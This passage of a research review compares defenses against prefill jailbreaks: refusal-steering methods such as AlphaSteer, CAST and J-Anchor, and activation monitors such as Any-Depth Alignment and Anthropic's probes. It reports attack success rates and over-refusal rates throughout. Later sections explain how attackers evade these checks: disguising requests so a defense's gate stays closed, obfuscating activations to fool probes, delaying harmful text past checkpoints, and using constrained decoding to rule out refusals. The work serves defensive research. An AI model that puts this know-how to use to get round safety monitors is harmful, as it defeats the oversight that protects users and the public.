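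They tried two stronger versions of the attack on Qwen3-8B. In one, they also forced the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the model still refused all 82 requests. In the other, they left the forced reasoning open so the model could continue it. The model refused 95% of the time, but only after writing an average of 342 more tokens of compliant reasoning. By Struppek and colleagues' standard, any harmful instructions in those tokens would count as a successful attack despite the final refusal. Neither version forced more than one sentence of the final answer, so ACT has not been tested against the 500-token harmful answers that defeated harmful-prefix training.

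## Can refusal be restored inside a running model without retraining?

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Unlike circuit breakers and refusal training, it doesn't change the weights, so a provider can adjust it or switch it off without any training. A prefill weakens the refusal signal as the forced text goes on. An obvious remedy is to add that signal back, but it is hard to decide when to add it and how much.

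### Adding a refusal vector

The simplest method adds the refusal direction r to the activations at chosen layers, with a constant strength λ:

h′ = h + λr

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using seven attacks that disguise the request. The steered models refused almost every attack, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 92.4%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of them, but its GSM8K score fell from 96% to 1%. The formula doesn't depend on the request, so it steers a math problem toward refusal as strongly as a request for a bomb recipe.

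*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, a method that steers a model toward refusal only when it classifies a prompt as harmful. CAST uses one vector, v, that induces refusal and another, c, that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It computes the cosine similarity between an activation and its projection onto c, and adds v only if the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold. A grid search picks the threshold and the layer. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, adding v for every prompt raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 98.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 91.8%. With CAST, the model refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones.

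A threshold chosen on one kind of harmless text can wrongly flag another kind as harmful. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST, all three models scored 0% on two math tests because the readings for math problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Yang and colleagues also ran CAST, but their steered Llama-3.1-8B scored 83% on GSM8K, compared with 84% without steering. The 0% scores therefore probably came from a particular choice of layer and threshold rather than from conditional steering in general.

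Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, replaces the switch with a matrix Δ that computes a different vector for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones. To get the first property, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of about 14,000 harmless prompts and found the directions in which those activations have almost no component. Δ uses only the part of h that lies in those directions. They then fitted Δ on 2,000 harmful prompts so that Δh approximates r.

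Suppose activations are two-dimensional, with harmless ones on the horizontal axis, such as (3, 0), and a harmful one at (3, 1). Keeping only the vertical part gives (0, 0) for the harmless activation and (0, 1) for the harmful one. A matrix that maps (0, 1) to r then steers the harmful activation and leaves the harmless one unchanged. Real activations don't separate so cleanly, so Sheng and colleagues typically treat the 60% of directions with the least harmless activity as if they had none.

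AlphaSteer stopped between 92% and 98% of the attacks on average, and the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by less than 3 points on each model. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a worse balance between safety and usefulness for AlphaSteer, especially on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss of usefulness. That paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison mainly shows that AlphaSteer's results depend on who sets it up.

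### Why these methods miss prefills

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues tested prefills. Yang and colleagues ran all three methods against their one-sentence opening and their 500-token prefill. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Llama-3.1-8B, 500 tokens | Gemma 4 E4B, short | Gemma 4 E4B, 500 tokens | Qwen3.5-4B, short | Qwen3.5-4B, 500 tokens |
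|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 65.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Constant vector | 42.8% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 82.8% | 91.1% |
| CAST | 53.4% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 77.6% | 74.1% | 89.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 93.6% | 56.9% | 85.6% |

With the constant vector, Gemma 4 refused 80.0% of harmless XSTest prompts and still continued most of the harmful prefills. Yang and colleagues had already halved the vector's usual strength because full strength caused too much over-refusal. The vector worked better against short prefills on Qwen3-8B, where it cut the ASR from 67.7% to 5.8%, though two thirds of the 500-token prefills still succeeded. AlphaSteer's published settings cover only one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, so imperfect tuning may explain some of its failures on the others, but it can't explain the 89.8% on Llama.

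One likely cause is that the correction's strength is constant. A harmful answer that is already hundreds of tokens long pushes the model to continue more strongly than a single friendly sentence does. Kwon likewise found that a fixed correction failed once the response opened with a promise of detailed instructions.

The timing of steering may also matter. CAST checks its condition in the model's first pass over the text and adds the refusal vector only in later passes. When there is a prefill, the first pass includes the forced text, so steering starts only after the model has processed all of it. Sheng and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer's matrix on activations at the end of prompts, which does little to determine how it behaves in the middle of a harmful answer.

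Mitra (2026) argues more generally, in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, that a defense that intervenes only when activations look unlike harmless ones will miss any attack whose activations look harmless, no matter how often it checks. This is true almost by definition, so the practical question is how often prefills produce such activations. Mitra's experiments addressed this question, but according to a note added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the results unsupported. A defense can avoid part of the problem by reading activations before the forced text begins, at a position the prefill cannot affect.

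### How J-Anchor works

J-Anchor, a defense published by Yang and colleagues in November 2026, measures the strength of the model's refusal and harm signals just before the reply starts. It then raises the refusal signal wherever it falls below a target based on that measurement.

The readings come from the Jacobian lens, which Yang and colleagues also used to track the two signals through a prefill. It approximates all the layers after a given one with a single matrix:

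J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation at the given layer, and h_final is an activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average is over generic text, so each layer needs only one J for all requests. Let w be the vector the model uses to score a word, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Then Jᵀw is the direction in the middle layer that favors that word.

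Yang and colleagues derive one direction from each word on their lists of refusal and harmfulness words, which include some entries in other languages. Because the refusal directions overlap, the method condenses them into a smaller set of perpendicular axes that keeps at least 90% of their combined strength. It keeps one axis for harmfulness. As in their earlier measurements, a score of 0 is the harmless average.

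*Silent Alarm* (2026) gives some independent support for reading requests this way. It applied the same lens at the last prompt token in six models and found that the signal follows the meaning of danger, not just the vocabulary.

J-Anchor takes a reading, called the anchor, at the token in the assistant header that names the speaker. Rᵢ is the anchor score on refusal axis i, and H is the harmfulness score.

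A gate first decides whether to act at all. At each of three layers, it takes the larger of H and the score on the main refusal axis, then averages the three results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model runs unchanged for the whole reply. Otherwise, each refusal axis gets a target:

Tᵢ = ρ · max(Rᵢ, H)

The multiplier ρ is 2 for Gemma 4 and 3 for the other models. At each later token, with current score zᵢ, J-Anchor computes the shortfall and adds it along the axis uᵢ:

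δᵢ = σᵢ · max(0, Tᵢ − zᵢ)

h ← h + ‖h‖ · (δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + …)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation used to standardize the score, and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. J-Anchor applies the correction in the layers between 40% and 85% of the model's depth. Over the forced text, it corrects every axis whose score is below a positive target. Once the model is writing its own tokens, J-Anchor corrects an axis only if its score is below both the target and the anchor score Rᵢ.

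Take a single axis with R = 2, H = 3 and ρ = 3. The target is 3 × 3 = 9. Suppose that at some forced token the score has dropped to 1, σ is 0.02 and the activation has length 10. Then

δ = 0.02 × (9 − 1) = 0.16

and J-Anchor adds 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 units along the axis. If the harmless average cosine is 0.01, the activation's cosine with the axis rises from 0.03 to about 0.187, a new score of 8.8. It lands slightly short of 9 because the addition also makes the vector longer. Later, while the model writes its own text, a score of 2.5 triggers nothing, but a score of 1.5 triggers a push back up toward 9.

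The example shows that this goes beyond Yang and colleagues' description of it as restoring lost refusal. The target is a multiple of the original reading, and a strong harmfulness score can set that target even if the refusal score was low. The multiplier ρ also has to compensate for the mismatch between the separate scales for the header and the reply, which may be one reason it needs tuning. Raising ρ lowers the attack success rate further but also increases refusals of harmless prompts.

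### How well it holds

Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor on three sets of harmful requests. The ASR ranges below cover all three, and the last two columns give refusal rates on harmless prompts without and with the defense.

| Model | ASR, short prefill | ASR, 500-token prefill | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0–3.8% | 0.0–2.5% | 7.6% → 7.6% | 22.0% → 23.3% |
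| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% | 22.7% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0–0.3% | 0.0–1.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% | 11.7% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0–5.0% | 1.0–11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% | 11.0% → 11.7% |

On the first three models, J-Anchor kept the attack success rate at or below 3.8% with a short prefill and 2.5% with a long one, where nearly all the other steering methods failed. On Qwen3-8B, however, 11.5% of the 500-token prefills succeeded on StrongREJECT. J-Anchor blocked attacks about as well as rerouting on the two models where Yang and colleagues ran both, and it caused far fewer OKTest refusals on Qwen3.5-4B.

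A second language-model judge gave broadly similar attack success rates. For Qwen3-8B, its rate was 4.5% on StrongREJECT but 9.4% on HarmBench, compared with the first judge's 2.5% on HarmBench. Qwen3-8B was the hardest model to protect under both judges.

The judges disagreed much more about over-refusal. Without a defense, Gemma 4 refused 22.7% of OKTest prompts according to the first judge and 3.0% according to the second. With J-Anchor, the second judge's figure rose to 11.7%, which makes the increase in over-refusal on this model look larger. The comparison with Any-Depth Alignment, the monitor from Zhang and colleagues, also depends on the judge. On Gemma 4, its probe version refused 60.4% of XSTest prompts according to one judge and 12.8% according to the other, while J-Anchor refused 16.0% and 15.6%.

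The tests on harmless requests didn't use prefills, so it is unknown how J-Anchor affects legitimate prefilling when a harmless request opens the gate.

### Which parts do the work

Yang and colleagues removed or changed one part of J-Anchor at a time and repeated the 500-token test. They used 100 competition math problems from MATH500.

| Version | Qwen3.5-4B: ASR | XSTest refusals | MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | XSTest refusals | MATH500 |
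|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full J-Anchor | 0.0–1.0% | 6.4% | 87% | 0.0–2.5% | 7.6% | 55% |
| No gate | 0.0–0.3% | 8.8% | 43% | 0.0–3.2% | 8.0% | 23% |
| Same target for every request | 0.0–1.3% | 42.0% | 87% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 55% |
| No harmfulness score in target | 9.0–23.9% | 8.0% | 87% | 31.0–44.4% | 8.0% | 55% |
| Correction in forced text only | 7.0–18.2% | 6.4% | 87% | 5.0–12.8% | 7.6% | 55% |
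| Correction after forced text only | 1.0–4.8% | 8.4% | 87% | 2.0–8.2% | 8.0% | 55% |

Without the gate, math scores fall by half or more, while protection against prefills hardly changes. A score of 0 on an axis is only the average for harmless requests, so many of them score slightly above 0 on at least one axis. The multiplier then enlarges that score into a target, and the correction acts on many tokens in a long solution. XSTest refusals barely changed, so an over-refusal test alone would not have revealed this damage. All the versions with a gate have identical math scores, which suggests that the gate rarely opens on math problems.

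The harmfulness score, H, matters most on Llama. If the target depends only on the refusal scores at the header, an axis with a low initial score gets a low target or none, and the long prefill succeeds on up to 44.4% of requests. Including H gives every axis a minimum target. This is the best evidence that a defense can use the persistent harmfulness signal, although J-Anchor measures that signal before the attack, not during it.

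Correcting only the model's own tokens works surprisingly well, given that the same restriction restored almost no refusals in Kwon's experiment. But Kwon added a fixed-size vector over a short window, whereas J-Anchor keeps checking for up to 512 tokens and adjusts the size of its correction each time. The outcome measures also differ, since Kwon counted refusals and Yang and colleagues counted harmful answers.

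They also kept the correction rule and changed the directions it acts on. The table gives the ASR on StrongREJECT with 500 forced tokens.

| Directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Random | 80.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Refusal words, without the Jacobian | 79.9% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
| Harmful average minus harmless average | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 17.9% |
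| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

The Jacobian clearly helps for refusal words. But a plain difference of means, taken at the header, comes close to J-Anchor without using the lens. Yang and colleagues tuned the difference-of-means version on the test sets' short-prefill results, which favors it, and they don't report its over-refusal rate. Even so, a constant refusal vector left Llama's attack success rate at 87.5%, so J-Anchor's advantage over older steering seems to come more from measuring the shortfall and correcting it repeatedly than from the lens.

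### Random directions on Gemma 4

Yang and colleagues found that on Gemma 4, random directions stopped the long-prefill attack almost as well as refusal directions did, and also cut the attack success rate for short prefills to 0.3%. They do not explain this result.

The pushes may simply be making the model's text incoherent. The low ASR doesn't rule this out because gibberish counts as a failed attack, as it does with circuit breakers. Other steering experiments make this plausible. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations using random directions and often got incoherent or irrelevant text. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identified directions that disrupt coherent output whether one adds or subtracts them. In one test of refusal steering, 70% to 100% of the output was mostly incoherent.

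A disturbance can also cause real refusals. Subtracting one of those disruptive directions made a Llama model refuse every time, and some of Kwon's random vectors also restored refusal. Reading the Gemma 4 replies, or scoring them for coherence and refusal, would distinguish the two explanations.

Until someone does that, J-Anchor's perfect score on Gemma 4 is weak evidence that it restores refusal there, because a control with the same gate but random directions did just as well. The good scores on harmless tasks show only that the gate usually stays closed during those tasks. On the other three models, at least half of the long prefills still succeeded when the directions were random, so the choice of direction clearly matters there.

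### Disguised requests

A prefill cannot alter the anchor, so an attacker would have to alter the request. Disguising the request can lower the reading enough to keep the gate closed, and even a smaller drop reduces the target.

Yang and colleagues combined prefills with disguised requests on Qwen3.5-4B, with 100 requests per attack. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request, and Crescendo leads up to it over several turns. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without J-Anchor, then with it.

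| Attack | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% → 1% | 59% → 1% | 92% → 7% |
| PAIR | 58% → 21% | 61% → 11% | 92% → 12% |
| TAP | 32% → 4% | 76% → 3% | 84% → 4% |
| Crescendo | 28% → 7% | 35% → 5% | 89% → 14% |

The Crescendo results show how much J-Anchor depends on its gate. With the long prefill, the gate opened in 84 of the 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer, compared with 13 of the 16 where it never opened. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the gate not opening, but that doesn't fully explain PAIR's successes. The gate opened on 89% of PAIR's requests, so at least 10 of its 21 successes without a prefill happened while J-Anchor was active.

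None of these is a full adaptive attack. The researchers optimized the GCG, PAIR and TAP requests against the undefended model, then reused them. Crescendo adjusts to the defended model's replies, but without using any information about the anchor or the gate. Sheng and colleagues gave AlphaSteer a harder test by letting GCG search with full access to the defense. The model resisted 95.5% of the attacks, compared with 79.5% with a constant vector and 57.5% with no defense. That search ran for only 200 steps and did not include a prefill.

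An attacker who knew J-Anchor's design could search for wording that keeps the gate's score below 0.75. Such wording may already exist for some models. The code disguise that Chua and colleagues studied kept both signals near harmless levels in Llama-3.1-8B, and Yang and colleagues did not test it. If the gate stays closed, J-Anchor does nothing for the rest of the reply, even if the harmful content becomes clear in the activations as the model writes.

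## Can a monitor of internal states stop a forced continuation?

Unlike circuit breakers, refusal training and steering, a monitor reads a model's activations without changing them. If they indicate harmful content, the software around the model stops generation and can show a refusal message instead. If the monitor raises no alarm, the reply is the same one the undefended model would have written, so monitoring can't cause the gibberish that some of the other defenses do. Its drawback is that false alarms cut off harmless answers.

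### Harmfulness probes beside rerouting

Zou and colleagues tested this alternative in their circuit-breaker paper. They trained two types of probe, one linear and one a small neural network with two hidden layers, on the same harmful and harmless text they used for rerouting. They used activations from every token of each reply, taken at layer 16 in Mistral-7B and the last layer in Llama-3-8B. During generation, a single flagged token halted the reply. The researchers set the thresholds so that the monitored models refused about as many harmless real-world requests as the rerouted models did.

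| Defense | Mistral-7B, average ASR | Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B, average ASR | Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

The averages cover plain harmful requests and four attacks, none of which is a prefill. On Mistral, the neural-network probe did slightly better than rerouting against handwritten jailbreaks and attacks on the input vectors. It did much worse on plain requests. With the probe, 12.5% of these still produced harmful answers, compared with 4.9% with rerouting, so the probe missed some harmful text even when the request was undisguised.

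Zou and colleagues caution that the attacker in these tests did not know about the probe or optimize against it. They credit the probes' success mainly to checking the activations throughout the reply, which gives the monitor many chances to catch an attack.

Those repeated checks also create many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a harmless reply has 300 tokens and each has an independent 0.01% chance of triggering the probe. The chance of halting the reply is then 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. Real tokens aren't independent, but a probe that acts on any single token needs a very low false-alarm rate per token.

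### Putting the header back in the middle of an answer

Any-Depth Alignment (Zhang et al., released October 2025, published at ICLR 2026) checks less often and at a different kind of token. At regular intervals, such as every 25 tokens, it makes a temporary copy of the conversation that the user never sees and adds the assistant header to the end, as if a new reply were about to begin.

In the lookahead version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens after the header. If they contain a refusal, the software shows it and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues. This version requires no training or access to activations.

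In the probe version, the model writes nothing after the header. The software takes the activation h at one header token and applies a linear classifier with learned weights w and b:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues read the word "assistant" in the header at layer 15. They trained the probe on about 11,000 harmful answers and 22,000 harmless ones. They cut each to 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave about 660,000 examples for training and validation.

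A check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is, because the software already stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens. A separate 8-billion-parameter classifier has to process the whole text again, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token reply.

### Why the header separates harmful text better

The header comes immediately before every reply, so refusal training teaches the model to decide there whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues argue that the header tokens therefore accumulate evidence of harm from all the preceding text. A token in the middle of an answer probably has more to do with predicting the next word. Inserting a header returns the model to the point where its safety training works, with the harmful answer now part of the evidence.

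The measurements fit this explanation. Linear probes on the header reached over 99.5% accuracy on validation data in every model family, and probes on the latest generated token did worse at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header activations for harmful and harmless text moved further apart as the answers got longer, while those for the latest token became more mixed. The benefit depends on which token the software inserts. Any special token from the header, or the word "assistant" on its own, worked much better than a line break.

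They also tracked features linked to refusal in Gemma 2. The features stayed almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then rose sharply at the inserted header. This was a single example, and the tool that identified the features came from the base model rather than the chat version.

The probe's high accuracy may come partly from recognizing one model's writing style. A single GPT model, which Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, wrote all the harmful training answers, while the harmless ones came from other sources. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because the lookahead version has no trained classifier and still produces refusals.

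### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

To test long prefills, Zhang and colleagues had the same fine-tuned GPT model answer harmful requests from four benchmarks, then used the first d tokens of each answer as a prefill, with d as high as 2,500. The full answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. A monitor succeeded if a check flagged the text, while models without a monitor had to refuse within the next 50 tokens.

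The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 forced tokens. The ranges cover the four benchmarks.

| Defense | Harmful prefills refused or flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Harmful-prefix training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, an external classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
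| Granite Guardian 3.3, an external classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, lookahead | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The probe's detection rate stayed close to 100% at every depth on all the open-weight models tested. The lookahead version depends more on the model's own safety training, and it did less well on a small DeepSeek model. The probe still flagged nearly everything on that model, so the model's activations apparently distinguished harmful text even when the model failed to write a refusal.

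The same GPT model wrote the test prefills and the harmful training answers, so this test can't rule out that the probe recognizes that model's style. Yang and colleagues re-tested the original probe for Llama-3.1-8B on 500-token prefills from a modified Gemma 3. The probe kept the attack success rate at or below 0.3%, so it does detect harmful text from another source.

Without a defense, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, refused fewer than 25% of requests from one benchmark after a 100-token prefill, and between 0% and 15% after longer prefills. Zhang and colleagues could not read the model's activations, so they imitated the lookahead version by adding another assistant turn through the public interface. This restored the refusal rate to at least 90% at every prefill length. These results are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic's newer models reject prefills.

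The probe is less clearly superior against attacks that disguise the request. On Qwen2.5-7B, four such attacks had an average success rate of 5.0% on one benchmark and 8.0% on another, so the paper's headline figure of below 3% doesn't hold for every model. With Granite Guardian, an external classifier, the average attack success rate was lower in nine of the ten comparisons across five models. The probe's main advantage over a good external classifier is therefore that it uses little enough compute to run throughout a reply.

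### How many harmless answers does the probe stop?

Zhang and colleagues counted only the monitor's own alarms in the 0.4% XSTest figure for Gemma-2-9B. The undefended model already refused 14.0% of the prompts, and a monitor can't turn those refusals into answers, so a user of the monitored model would still see at least 14.0% refusals.

Yang and colleagues instead counted refusals in the final replies, whether they came from the model or the monitor. Their first judge was WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize refusals, and their second was the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used the original probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. No probes existed for Qwen3.5-4B or Gemma 4 E4B, so they trained new ones with the published code. Each cell gives the refusal rate without the probe, then with it.

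| Model | XSTest refusals, WildGuard | OKTest refusals, WildGuard | XSTest refusals, DeepSeek | OKTest refusals, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 8.4% | 22.0% → 22.0% | 6.8% → 6.8% | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% → 21.2% | 11.0% → 30.0% | 2.8% → 3.2% | 1.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% → 40.8% | 11.7% → 52.3% | 4.4% → 4.8% | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% → 60.4% | 22.7% → 68.0% | 9.2% → 12.8% | 3.0% → 9.0% |

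On Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the 8% to 22% comes from the model itself, so the re-test result is consistent with the original paper's. On Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, WildGuard's rates rise by 35 to 48 points, and the difference in counting can't explain that increase.

The judges may disagree because a halted reply often ends partway through a helpful answer. WildGuard might classify such a fragment as a refusal. DeepSeek was instructed to judge whether the model had genuinely tried to help, and a fragment can pass that test. Yang and colleagues counted empty replies as refusals in the DeepSeek evaluation, so the halted replies probably contained some text. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek's low rates miss many false alarms.

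The math tests check for false alarms without relying on recognizing refusals. With the probe, the number of correct answers on 100 GSM8K problems fell from 94 to 86 for Qwen3.5 and from 94 to 85 for Gemma 4. On 100 MATH500 problems, it fell from 92 to 80 for Qwen3.5 and from 90 to 87 for Gemma 4. A monitor can lower these scores only by stopping solutions, so on Qwen3.5 it must have stopped at least 8 harmless solutions on GSM8K and 12 on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues had reported no false alarms on GSM8K or a similar math test with Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores did not change.

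The new probes may be worse than the originals. On Gemma 4, 6.9% to 8.9% of the 500-token prefills still succeeded, so the probe missed more attacks and also stopped more harmless replies. A threshold that was only too strict would have caused false alarms but few misses. But poor training of the new probes can't fully explain the gap, because WildGuard's refusal rates also rose by 17 to 19 points on Qwen3-8B, which had an original probe.

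Repeated checks would make a weak probe raise false alarms on many more replies. The harmless replies in the re-test could have up to 256 tokens, which allows about ten checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probe would stop about 40% of full-length replies.

Writing style could also contribute, since the newer models may write harmless answers in a detailed, structured style that resembles the harmful training answers. Length is another possible cause. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, found that probes generalize poorly from short to long contexts. The training examples for Any-Depth Alignment stopped at 500 tokens, while the math solutions could run to 1,024 or 2,048. Length could explain some of the lost math answers, but not the alarms on XSTest, where replies were shorter than the training text. Recording when and where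 the probe raised an alarm would help separate these explanations.

The lookahead version's scores matched the undefended models' on both math tests, so it stopped no correct solutions. Its XSTest refusal rates were between 25.6% and 48.0% when measured with WildGuard and between 11.6% and 20.4% with DeepSeek. Some of the increase in refusals may come from the test setup, because Yang and colleagues used a broader list of refusal phrases on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. This makes false alarms more likely without improving the measured protection.

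### Reducing false alarms

Other researchers get better results from ordinary generated tokens by combining evidence across several of them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that isolated alarming words often trigger a monitor that relies on its highest single-token score. The monitor caught a larger share of harmful exchanges, at a 1% false-alarm rate, when an alarm required evidence from several segments of the text.

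Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar approach for Anthropic's models. During training, they average the probe's score z over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A positive score indicates harmful content. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is (10 − 30) / 16 = −1.25, so the single spike doesn't cause an alarm, though a steady run of moderately positive scores does.

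They also had to handle harmful answers that begin harmlessly. The training labels apply to a whole exchange, so an ordinary loss would push the probe to score even the harmless opening as harmful. Their loss gives more weight to the tokens where the averaged score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and still learn from the harmful part.

Their probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, close to that of a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang and colleagues compared the header with the latest token using one token and one layer at a time, so the header's advantage might be smaller against a probe that combines many tokens and layers.

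In the full system, when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the reply is stopped. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, but the combined system would have refused only 0.05% of all traffic. The second step therefore removes nearly all of the alarms from a probe set to be sensitive, and Any-Depth Alignment has no such step.

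The system covers only one category of weapons, which makes its low refusal rate easier to achieve. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier. Google has also deployed probes in Gemini, and its researchers likewise found that pairing probes with a language-model classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

### Monitoring the request or the answer

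Kwon's prompt probe, which a prefill can't affect, flagged every harmful request in the prefill test and none of a set of ordinary instructions. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training it on more varied harmful requests made it more sensitive to unfamiliar wording, but raised the XSTest false-alarm rate to 64%.

The prompt may also not contain enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt, but Kwon could separate them almost perfectly. Part of the difference probably comes from the data, since Kwon's main test used plainly worded requests.

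Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model starts combining the pieces in its answer. They compared a single classifier that reads the request and answer together with a pair of classifiers that check them separately. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the pair, though these counts are small. An answer that uses code words may only make sense alongside the request that defined them. Both systems used classifiers that read text, but the same reasoning applies to probes.

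An activation in the answer depends on the request and on everything written since, so a probe that reads it has access to both. The probe can also respond to harm that appears late in the answer. J-Anchor, by contrast, uses the request to determine whether to act at all during a reply.

A monitor that checks the answer may let some harmful text appear before stopping it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker could also delay the harmful part until after a fixed checkpoint. The monitor can limit this problem by checking until the reply ends. With a check every 25 tokens, an attacker who forces 500 tokens gets at most 25 new ones before the next check, and a provider could withhold those until the check finishes.

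Timing therefore needs its own measurements. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that monitors both the request and the answer, and a benchmark that tests whether a detector avoids flagging harmless openings and flags unsafe content when it begins. Scoring only finished replies doesn't distinguish an early, accurate stop from one that comes after the harmful instructions.

### When an attacker disguises the activations

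A linear probe reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation h to one score, w·h + b. An attacker who can lower that score without changing what the model writes will get past the probe, even if the rest of the activation still contains evidence of harm.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) tested many monitors against attackers who tried to evade them and found that none was robust. The attackers could make the activations resemble those of harmless text while the model continued to behave harmfully. Attacks designed to fool detectors of unusual activations also fooled linear and neural-network probes, at least partly. Activations that get past such a detector fall within the normal range for harmless text, so a probe trained to recognize harmless text tends to accept them too.

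This weakens the argument that harmful output must pass through recognizable internal states. A monitor's high accuracy on ordinary attacks also doesn't show how hard such disguises are to find.

Probes that read the generated answer held up better than probes that read the input, and reading several layers also helped. To evade such a monitor, an attacker has to keep the score low at many positions and layers while the model still writes something useful. These findings favor continuous monitoring, but they don't establish that any particular monitor is secure. Zhang and colleagues did not test Any-Depth Alignment against attacks that try to disguise the activations at the inserted header.

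Attackers usually can't see a hosted model's activations, so they have to work from its replies or develop an attack on an open-weight model and hope it transfers. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence about the first approach. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the researchers' combined system and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. That result includes the second classifier and covers jailbreaks in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how a probe alone would handle prefills. Someone running an open-weight model can remove the monitor from the software instead of trying to fool it.

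## What if the attacker constrains every token, not only the opening?

A prefill of any length fixes only the start of a reply, and the model generates the rest freely. Constrained decoding can restrict every token until the reply is complete. If the constraint excludes the words of a refusal, the model can't refuse, however strongly its activations favor refusing.

### What developers use constrained decoding for

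Programs that call a language model usually need its reply in an exact format. The developer describes this format in a schema that lists the reply's fields, such as a product's name and price, and the type of value each one holds. The reply is commonly in a text format called JSON. Small open-weight models often get such formats wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) lists prices written as text instead of numbers, missing fields and malformed JSON among their usual mistakes.

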